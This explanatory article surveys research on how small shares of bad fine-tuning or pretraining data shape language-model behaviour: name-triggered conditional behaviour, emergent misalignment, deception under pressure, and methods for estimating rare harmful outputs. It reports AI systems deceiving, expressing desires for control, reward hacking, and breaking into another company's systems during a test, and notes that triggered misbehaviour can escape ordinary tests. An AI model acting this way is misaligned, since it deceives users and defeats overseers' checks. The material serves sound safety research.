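Adding good training examples until the bad ones are a tiny share of the data can backfire if the bad ones have a distinguishing feature. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), using bird names from an 1838 book. In 600 training examples, a user called Michael asked for a kind of bird and received a name no longer in use. The researchers fine-tuned small language models on these examples and asked them general questions unrelated to birds. Another language model judged whether the answers showed a 19th-century persona.

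After training on the 600 examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1 percent of its answers to Michael. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which users called James or Alice asked the same questions and received names still in use today. The historical names made up only about 3 percent of the combined data, but the persona appeared in 71.9 percent of answers to Michael and remained rare in answers to other users.

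An image classifier behaved in the same way. Clarke and colleagues took a network that recognised handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, along with other digits that were labelled correctly. They then tested it on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, which these digits had never had in training. The network classified 9.8 percent of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5 percent. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2 percent, so extra data alone did not cause the rise.

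Frequency matching can't explain these results. In the bird experiment, Michael always received historical names, with or without the added examples, and the training data contained no general questions. The added examples changed how the model generalised from bird questions to general questions.

Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on regression, a method that divides an effect among several possible causes. In the 600 examples, the bird task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with the old-fashioned answers. Training tends to favour small changes to a model, and because the task takes up much more of the text than the name does, linking the style to the task requires a smaller change. The model therefore links the style to bird questions and doesn't use it when Michael asks about something else. The examples with James and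 Alice contain the same task without the old style, so a model trained on them as well can fit all the data only by linking the style to the name.

Their formula for the share of the behaviour that carries over to new tasks when the marker is present is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here n_p is the number of marked examples and n_c is the number of contrasting ones. The similarity q is 1 if the contrasting examples use the same task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists changes tied to the task and to the marker. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 marked examples, the formula gives:

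| Contrasting examples | Same task (q = 1) | Unrelated task (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| 1,000 | 37 percent | 3 percent |
| 5,000 | 63 percent | 3 percent |
| 100,000 | 76 percent | 3 percent |

Other tests support the role of contrast. In the bird experiment, general instructions had no effect, and the strongest effect came from modern names for the same species that the marked examples gave historical names. In a related experiment, the behaviour was answering in German, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the users' names from all the examples. But the formula doesn't explain why enough marked examples sometimes worked without any contrast, and Clarke and colleagues call it a simplified hypothesis. They tested only two small language models and found that the model judging the 19th-century persona was lenient.

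Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with misaligned behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also reports that common remedies can hide such behaviour from ordinary tests while leaving it in certain contexts. In the running example, a developer might also train the model on many other websites' good answers to the miracle-cure site's questions. This could make the model safer for most users but also strengthen its association between the site's name and bad advice. Tests that leave out the name would show only the improvement.

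### What an overall share can predict

If a model matches the conditional frequencies in its training data, the overall share of bad behaviour limits how often the model behaves badly in common kinds of context. When 1 percent of all the data is bad and one kind of context makes up a share w of the data, the bad rate in that context can't exceed 0.01/w. A context that makes up 10 percent of the data can be at most 10 percent bad, while one that makes up 1 percent can be entirely bad.

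By similar arithmetic, contexts in which bad answers outnumber good ones must make up less than 2 percent of the data, since otherwise more than 1 percent of all answers would be bad. If each answer is simply good or bad, a model under argmax therefore answers badly less than 2 percent of the time on the training mix of questions. The exact rate could be as low as zero and can't be worked out from the overall share of bad answers.

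These limits hold only for the mix of questions in the training data, so they don't cover contexts that the data lacks, such as Michael's questions about subjects other than birds. To predict the rate of bad behaviour in such contexts, a developer would need to know which features the bad examples share and whether similar good examples lack them.

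## Small shares of bad data with large effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can also make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, according to *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). Such answers range from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity.

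Simple frequency matching doesn't predict this. All the code in Betley and colleagues' data was insecure, so a model that matched the data would write insecure code. But the data contained no questions about politics or human nature, so if only the frequency of a behaviour in the data mattered, the model's answers to such questions should not have changed. Likelihood training doesn't determine how a model answers questions unlike those in its training data. In the running example, 1,000 bad answers about medicine could therefore lead to bad answers about money or crime, at a rate with no fixed relation to the 1 percent.

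### How much bad data it takes

Every example in the insecure-code dataset was bad, but Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of bad examples in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent were correct. Each finance, health or law set had either only obvious errors or only subtle ones, while the code sets had only obvious errors. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, and another language model graded the answers at temperature 0.

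The first test used 100 new questions on the same subject as the training data. The table shows the percentage of answers graded poor or dangerous, so accuracy is 100 minus each figure. In each pair, the first figure is for obvious errors and the second for subtle ones.

| Bad examples in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 49 | 85 / 67 | 77 / 84 | 90 / 85 |
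| 75 percent | 29 | 58 / 6 | 56 / 22 | 41 / 10 |
| 50 percent | 10 | 10 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| 25 percent | 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 10 percent | 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second test used general questions that might bring out harmful intentions. These are the percentages of answers that scored 4 or 5 on a scale from harmless (1) to evil (5):

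| Bad examples in training | Code | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0 | 22.5 / 38.9 | 29.7 / 46.5 |
| 75 percent | 0 | 9.5 / 5.0 | 2.3 / 0 |
| 50 percent or less | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The table omits health because the published figures for it are identical to those for finance, presumably by mistake.

Ouyang and colleagues' counts of bad answers don't support their claim that even 10 to 25 percent of bad data dramatically degrades performance. The number of excellent answers did fall sharply. In finance, the judge rated 89 of 100 answers excellent before fine-tuning and 16 of 99 after training with 10 percent obvious errors. But the bad examples may not have caused this drop, because the researchers never fine-tuned a model on correct examples alone.

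Temperature 0 probably explains much of the pattern, since argmax suppresses minority behaviour and amplifies majority behaviour. The rate of bad answers rises less abruptly than it would under argmax alone, but it stays at 10 percent or less until bad examples outnumber good ones. GPT-4o also started with a strong tendency to answer well, which 6,000 examples may not fully overcome. How often the same models would have answered badly at T = 1 can't be determined from this study.

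In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at OpenAI, also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. The model showed mild misalignment on unrelated questions once 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 percent of the data to have this effect. They warn against treating 25 percent as a safe limit, because deliberate data poisoning can work with much smaller shares.

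### Evidence at lower shares

The smallest bad share that Ouyang and colleagues tested was 10 percent, but Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 1 percent in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They mixed bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data and fine-tuned two small open models on the mixture. They then used MASK, a test in which a model is first asked a question neutrally, to find out what it believes, and then pressured to say something else. For example, the model might have to reassure customers about a product under investigation for harmful substances.

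After fine-tuning on ordinary data mixed with 1 percent bad medical data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25 percent lower than before fine-tuning, and more than 30 percent lower than after fine-tuning on the ordinary data alone. Llama-3.1-8B's score was 8 percent lower than before fine-tuning. These are relative changes, so a 25 percent drop would take a model from being honest 60 percent of the time to 45 percent.

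Results on a second test, DeceptionBench, were less consistent:

| Bad share | Qwen2.5-7B, deceptive answers | Llama-3.1-8B, deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9 percent | 25.7 percent |
| 2 percent | 22.8 percent | not reported |
| 5 percent | 25.0 percent | 21.1 percent |
| 10 percent | 26.1 percent | 26.0 percent |
| 20 percent | 26.3 percent | 23.5 percent |
| 30 percent | not reported | 30.6 percent |
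| 50 percent | not reported | 26.7 percent |

The percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 scenarios. If so, Qwen's rise at 2 percent amounts to seven more deceptive answers. Qwen was deceptive in 21.7 percent of cases before any fine-tuning, so the 2 percent mixture made it hardly more deceptive than the original model.

The large change on MASK may partly reflect how close the models already were to lying. If training adds 0.5 nats to the log odds of a bad answer, a rate of 50 percent rises to 62 percent, but a rate of 0.1 percent rises only to 0.16 percent. A change that is obvious in a test that puts the model under pressure can therefore be hard to detect in ordinary use, where bad answers are rare.

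*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that training data with 1 to 5 percent misaligned samples can cause substantial dishonesty, and that lowering the share helps only marginally. It seems to describe the same line of experiments, so it adds little independent support.

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. It became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored zero on their misalignment test.

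A model can also score zero on a general test for misalignment but show misalignment only in marked contexts. *Conditional misalignment* found this when poisonous fish recipes made up 10 to 30 percent of the data. Clarke and colleagues found that diluting bad data can strengthen such effects.

### Which examples are bad, and how

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that some bad examples affect a model more than others, a difference that the share of bad examples doesn't capture. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. They estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it would make to the model's weights with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. To check the estimates, they removed examples and trained the model again.

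After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers to about 45 percent of general questions. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. With only 5 percent of the examples, or about 295, the rate ranged from 20 to 60 percent depending on which ones the researchers chose.

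Those 295 examples were the model's entire fine-tuning set, so the result isn't comparable to a dataset that is 5 percent bad. It shows that a few hundred bad examples can be enough when there is no good advice to counteract them. The running example has 1,000 bad pairs, but also 99,000 good ones.

One of the most influential examples was advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but the correlation was only moderate. A standard filter for harmful content was also a weaker guide than the influence estimates.

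Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with subtly wrong advice causing slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because they excluded absurd or satirical answers as incoherent when scoring, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of those answers.

The most influential examples also differ between models. For car advice, influence rankings from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for the same model trained with different random seeds. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. A developer therefore can't rely on one model to find the most harmful examples for another.

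The measured rate also depends on the test questions. Paulo and colleagues divided their 44 questions into three groups. Models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, such as whether one can scuba dive without training, and less often to questions asking for everyday personal advice or for their views on the world. Safety questions are the closest to the training data, because they also ask for advice. Some of what researchers count as emergent misalignment may therefore be bad advice spreading to related subjects, which is less surprising than answers expressing a wish to rule the world.

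The training method also changes the rate of misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, 3.4 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same data, 0.3 percent were misaligned. But training all the weights on bad medical advice led to misalignment in roughly a quarter of answers, so the low rate does not hold for full fine-tuning in general.

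### Documents about AI in pretraining

Researchers can also test small shares of data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For two versions, they added synthetic documents amounting to about 1 percent of the tokens. These documents, such as news articles and stories, described AI systems facing a dilemma and choosing either the aligned or the misaligned action. For another version, they filtered out most text about AI.

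The researchers then gave the models dilemmas with two possible actions. The documents covered the situations in one set of questions and not those in the other:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 percent | 40 percent |
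| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 percent | 6 percent |

One percent of all text can be a large share of the text about a particular situation. Each question in the first set had about 2,800 documents of each type, so the added documents were probably most of a model's training text about that dilemma. Conditional frequencies could therefore explain the large effect of the aligned documents. But by the same reasoning, the misaligned documents should have pushed the rate close to 100 percent, and it rose by only six points. Training on descriptions of what some AI did apparently has a different effect from training on demonstrations of how to answer.

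The aligned documents still reduced misaligned behaviour after instruction and preference tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after this tuning, although it had done worse before.

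OpenAI tried the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. Its researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and kept a third copy as a baseline. All three then received the same reasoning training, which included no safety training. On the two-option dilemmas, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found.

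The differences mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversations, both sets of documents led to scores equal to or better than the baseline, and on one test the documents about misaligned AI helped more. In agentic tests, where the model takes actions and might secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

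The two studies agree about questions close to the documents. Tice and colleagues also found an effect on situations the documents did not cover, but those questions had the same format and concerned the same kinds of dilemma. OpenAI's tests were much less similar to the documents, so its results are better evidence about how a deployed system would act. But they don't rule out a broader effect, because OpenAI tried only one type of document and used only 340 million tokens, compared with 5.5 billion in each of Tice and colleagues' versions.

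Tice and colleagues report that documents of this kind also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not protect a model against misalignment from reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). When the researchers cut the documents' share of the training text from 50 percent to 1 percent, the model's misalignment score rose slightly.

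### A bad character or a damaged model

According to Wang and colleagues, emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model could already imitate. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Giving more weight to a malicious speaker makes the bad fine-tuning examples more probable, which reduces the loss. But such a speaker also behaves badly on other subjects, so the model's answers to unrelated questions get worse too. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which one bad step is evidence of a bad author, except that fine-tuning changes the model itself rather than its estimate of who wrote a single text.

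The rival explanation is that fine-tuning simply damages the model or wears away its earlier safety training. Several results count against this as the main cause:

- Fine-tuning on correct advice or secure code did not cause the misalignment, so it isn't a side effect of fine-tuning in general.
- A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, although it had no such training to lose.
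- In Hu and colleagues' mixtures, scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed.
- After training on insecure code, just 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1 percent. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tested the character explanation. Increasing the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and reducing the feature in misaligned models improved their answers. Drake and Eberstadt similarly found that removing the corresponding pattern of activity from a misaligned Qwen2.5 model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent.

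That still left half of the misaligned answers, so one character does not explain them all. Different datasets also led to different kinds of misbehaviour. For example, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Fine-tuning also seems to do some damage to the model. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after a few steps of training on harmless text written by people. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5 a long way back towards its state before alignment training, whether or not the model became misaligned.

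A model can learn a general character trait from bad data without amplifying it. Suppose a model learned that 1 percent of its answers come from an author who is malicious on every subject. Sampled at temperature 1, it would give malicious answers to unrelated questions about 1 percent of the time. In the studies with GPT-4o, the misalignment rate on unrelated questions was generally below the share of bad data, and often zero. The main exception is Hu and colleagues' result at 1 percent, which comes from a test designed to elicit lies.

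### Where the training frequency is still the best guide

The share of bad examples in the training data remains the best first estimate of a model's rate of bad behaviour if new questions resemble the training questions, nothing in them distinguishes the bad cases, and the operator samples at T = 1 from a model whose outputs post-training has not concentrated. For unrelated questions, the model's rate before fine-tuning is a better first estimate, because the share of bad examples doesn't determine how far their influence spreads. If the bad examples share a theme, a developer should expect more bad behaviour on related subjects than on distant ones.

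Even on familiar questions, a fine-tuned model may give bad answers less often than they appear in its training data. GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers about health or law before Ouyang and colleagues trained it. Likelihood training on data that is 1 percent bad would push that rate up towards 1 percent, but a short round of fine-tuning might not raise it all the way. For a model that rarely gives bad answers to begin with, 1 percent is therefore more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

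## What a small remaining rate means and how it is measured

A bad-output rate of 1 percent, or even one in a million, may be harmless in one use of a model and disastrous in another, depending on how much damage a single bad output can do and how many outputs the model produces.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the average over a long period matters. His *Low stakes alignment* explains that this requires developers to be able to collect new data and retrain a system before its mistakes do anything irreversible. If the bad answers in the running example are wrong film release dates, a 1 percent rate annoys some users until the developer retrains the model. If the bad answers are dangerous doses, retraining comes too late for anyone who has already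 taken one.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, k the number of decisions a system makes before retraining can take account of them, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a system that makes 100 times as many decisions loses a tenth as much on each. The limit is only useful if ρ × k, the damage a system could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano doesn't think low stakes guarantee safety, because a situation can also deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

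In high-stakes settings, a few decisions can cause an irreversible catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler, who led a team at Redwood Research working on this problem, points out in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that developers may have an excellent way to judge a model's outputs but find it too expensive to use on every output after release. The trained model then has to be right every time, or almost every time. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent example of a damaging single failure, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

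### How small rates add up

If each step independently has probability p of being bad, the probability of at least one bad step in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Bad rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.6 percent | 63 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent | 9.5 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent | 9.5 percent |

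A model that answers single questions and goes wrong in 1 percent of cases may be quite useful. An agent with the same rate at each step will do something bad in most tasks that take 100 steps. If bad steps cluster, as when a few authors are bad throughout, fewer tasks contain a bad step, but those tasks go much worse.

The number of bad answers also grows with the number of queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day. At one billion queries a day, a rate of one in a million produces about 1,000 bad answers daily. Even the rate of one in 96 million from the earlier single-choice example at T = 0.25 would produce about ten.

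The expected number of failures differs from the probability of having any. With a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million, a developer should expect an average of one failure a day, but about 37 percent of days will have none and some will have two or more. With a billion queries a day, keeping the probability of any failure that day at 1 percent would require a rate of about one in 100 billion.

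### Why argmax is not enough

Argmax gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so the only remaining randomness is in which prompts arrive. If the most probable answer to a rare prompt is bad, everyone who sends that prompt will get the bad answer. A developer who runs the same 1,000 test prompts under argmax with 100 random seeds therefore learns nothing after the first run.

Angell and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models on 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with writing a deceptive email to obtain someone's banking details. They took one greedy answer to each request and then sampled 10,000 answers at T = 1. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

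| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 percent | 99.5 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 percent | 74.0 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 percent | 17.9 percent |

Greedy decoding avoided most of the harmful answers but not all of them. The figures for 10,000 samples depend heavily on the model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63 percent of requests. Olmo's figure is low, so such false alarms are probably rarer than that, at least for its answers.

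A small change in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 percent chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". The second wording was the riskiest of the 25 paraphrases, so the typical change is smaller, but users also phrase their questions in many ways.

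A fault can also have a trigger that no ordinary test would include. A Redwood paper quoted in the AXRP interview describes a model that misbehaves whenever a hash of its input (a number computed by scrambling the text) starts with 80 zero bits. Only about one prompt in 10²⁴ would meet this condition, so even a billion random prompts a day for a billion years would be very unlikely to include one, although the paper describes the trigger as rare enough to be hard to find but common enough to occur in a large deployment. With 30 zero bits, the fault would occur about once a day at that volume, and a test of a million random prompts would still have a 99.9 percent chance of missing it.

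Tests should therefore vary the prompts as well as the seeds. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 always gets a bad answer and the rest never do. These are the probabilities of finding the fault with 10,000 answers:

| How the tester spends 10,000 answers | Probability of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| One prompt, 10,000 samples | 0.1 percent |
| 100 prompts, 100 samples each | 9.5 percent |
| 10,000 prompts, one sample each | nearly 100 percent |

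Repeated samples are still useful for measuring how risky a particular prompt is, but they don't replace testing more prompts when a developer wants the overall rate.

### What a clean test shows

The simplest way to estimate a bad rate is to draw n answers and count the bad ones. If there are none, the true rate may still be above zero, but it probably isn't much above 3/n. To see why, find the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5 percent chance:

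(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, more than 95 percent of such tests would produce at least one bad answer.

In the running example, 300 clean answers would show that the bad rate is probably below 1 percent, and 3,000 would show that it is probably below 0.1 percent. A test of 100 answers would be too small to detect suppression, because a model that copies the 1 percent rate exactly has a 37 percent chance of giving no bad answers. A developer would need 300 billion clean answers to show that the rate is below one in 100 billion.

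The rule holds only for the kind of prompts in the test, and only if the tester can recognise a bad answer. It also cannot distinguish between rates far below 1/n. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the count is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Making rare outputs common, then correcting for it

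Importance sampling can estimate smaller probabilities. Instead of sampling from the model itself, a researcher samples from a second model, called the proposal, that gives bad answers much more often. Each bad answer then counts only in proportion to how probable it is under the original model:

bad rate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x) over samples from the proposal

Here p(x) is the answer's probability under the original model, q(x) is its probability under the proposal, and h(x) is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one.

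Suppose the original model answers badly 0.01 percent of the time, and the proposal does so half the time because it makes every bad answer 5,000 times as probable. A sample of 1,000 answers from the proposal contains about 500 bad ones, each with a weight of 1/5,000. Their weights add to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.01 percent. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would have a 90 percent chance of containing no bad ones.

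In 2024, Wu and Hilton applied the method to prompts instead of answers. They tried to estimate how often tiny language models, set to always output their most probable token, would output a certain token on random prompts from artificial distributions. They found the true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They limited the estimation methods to about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for prompts that made the token more likely, gave the best estimates.

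Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't require finding a bad prompt. It fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary prompts and extrapolates into the tail. This did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. The Alignment Research Center, where both of them worked, still favours this approach because even billions of samples may contain no catastrophic prompt. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active one time in 100 and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If the same prompts activate all 20 features, the probability could be as high as 1 percent.

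Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare answers to a given prompt. They sampled from a version of the model altered by steering, the technique Karvonen used to change a chess model's skill. To keep the sampling distribution close to the original model's, they could mix the two models' probabilities or let the original model take over after the first few tokens. The method matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

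The smallest estimates need more caution. One is about 5 in a trillion, but the plain-sampling check used only 10,000 answers, too few to confirm a rate that low. Importance sampling is correct on average, but a finite sample can miss an important kind of bad answer. If half of a model's bad answers repeat a myth that the steered version almost never mentions, most estimates will be about half the true rate.

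### Forecasting from a small test

A developer also needs to know how risk will grow when users send far more prompts than the test contained. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt elicits a bad output, and studies how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

For the riskiest prompts, they found that −ln p tends to follow a power law in the number of prompts. Each tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies −ln p for the riskiest one by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.1 percent and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 percent. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives:

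| Number of prompts | −ln p | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1 percent |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1 percent |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6 percent |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13 percent |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 percent of their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were within that range, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the forecasts outside that range must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

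Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but may be much lower than the probability of the behaviour. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and checked them for a keyword, and their forecasts were still fairly accurate. They also found that the overall risk can be high even if no single prompt is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

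The forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. People trying to misuse a model will change their prompts when one fails, and others will use the model for new purposes. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes, and their largest simulated deployments were far smaller than a billion queries.

### Finding out what the rare failures look like

A rate alone doesn't show whether the bad answers are scattered errors or one popular myth, and decoding affects the two differently. To tell which they are, a developer needs examples that represent the model's actual failures. At a rate of one in 100,000, the developer would have to sample about 100,000 answers to find each example.

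Xun and colleagues built a benchmark to test more efficient ways of finding examples of a behaviour. They drew 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and labelled them for behaviours that software can recognise, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. The behaviours in the 21 tasks occur at rates from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. Each method has to build a sampler that produces the behaviour at least 10 percent of the time. Xun and colleagues then compare the sampler's examples with the model's real ones, using KL divergence in both directions. One direction penalises a sampler for missing common kinds of real example, and the other for producing examples that the original model would rarely give.

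No method was both accurate and light on compute. Writing a system prompt or steering the model took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. The baseline, which collects real examples by plain sampling and fine-tunes the model on them, caught up after about a million runs and kept improving. Xun and colleagues also tested five training methods from earlier research, and none clearly beat this baseline. Only one scored better, in one direction and at its largest budget, and the difference was less than the standard error.

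In one task, the original model was asked what "get sandbagged" means, and it swore in about one answer in 18,000. Those answers were mostly ordinary explanations that contained a swear word, whereas the steered model produced a string of nonsense with swear words in it. Anyone who studied only the steered examples would misunderstand how the original model fails.

Importance sampling estimates also need caution, because Xun and colleagues found that samplers gave better estimates of the rate when their examples were closer to the real ones. Mixing a steered model with the original, as Angell and colleagues do, brought the examples closer to the real ones. The benchmark covers only simple behaviours. The rates of two more complicated behaviours, which needed another model as judge, were even harder to estimate.

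### Quantilizers

Suppose a developer has measured how often a model behaves badly and now wants better answers than the model usually gives. Picking the highest-scoring answer is risky because the score may be wrong. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer as a compromise. It ranks the possible outputs of a trusted source, such as a model that imitates people, and picks one at random from the top-scoring fraction q.

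Let D(y) be the probability of output y under the source. The outputs that a quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to one again. Every output that it keeps has the new probability D(y)/q, and every output that it drops has probability zero. (An output on the boundary may get something in between.) No output can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely. Adding up all the bad outputs gives

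bad rate of the quantilizer ≤ bad rate of the source / q

In the running example, choosing from the top tenth can raise the bad rate from 1 percent to at most 0.01/0.1, or 10 percent. The quantilizer reaches this limit only if every bad answer ranks in the top tenth. The result for other cases depends on where the bad answers rank:

| Where the bad 1 percent ranks | Top half | Top tenth | Top hundredth |
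|---|---|---|---|
| All at the top | 2 percent | 10 percent | 100 percent |
| Spread evenly | 1 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| All at the bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit holds however inaccurate the score is. In the earlier calculation for reinforcement learning, scoring the bad answer half a point too high raised its rate from 1 to 60 percent. With the same scoring error, a quantilizer that uses the top tenth would keep the rate at or below 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to average harm, as long as harm is never negative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's result that average harm is at most ten times the source's for the top tenth and at most 100 times for the top hundredth. Quantilizing is also the best strategy among those with such a guarantee.

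*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a simple approximation, which is to sample N answers from a model and return the best one. If 1 percent of the model's answers are bad and N = 10, at least one of the ten is bad 9.6 percent of the time, so the returned answer is bad at most that often. The post expresses doubt that the method is worthwhile, because finding a one-in-a-million answer takes about a million samples and makes the guarantee a million times weaker.

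MIRI also warns that quantilizers do poorly when the same choice comes up repeatedly. Suppose causing a disaster takes ten particular steps in a row, and at each step one person in ten would take the harmful option. Only one person in ten billion would complete the sequence. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of options at every step would complete it every time if the harmful option always scored highest. If it picked from the top tenth of whole plans instead, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

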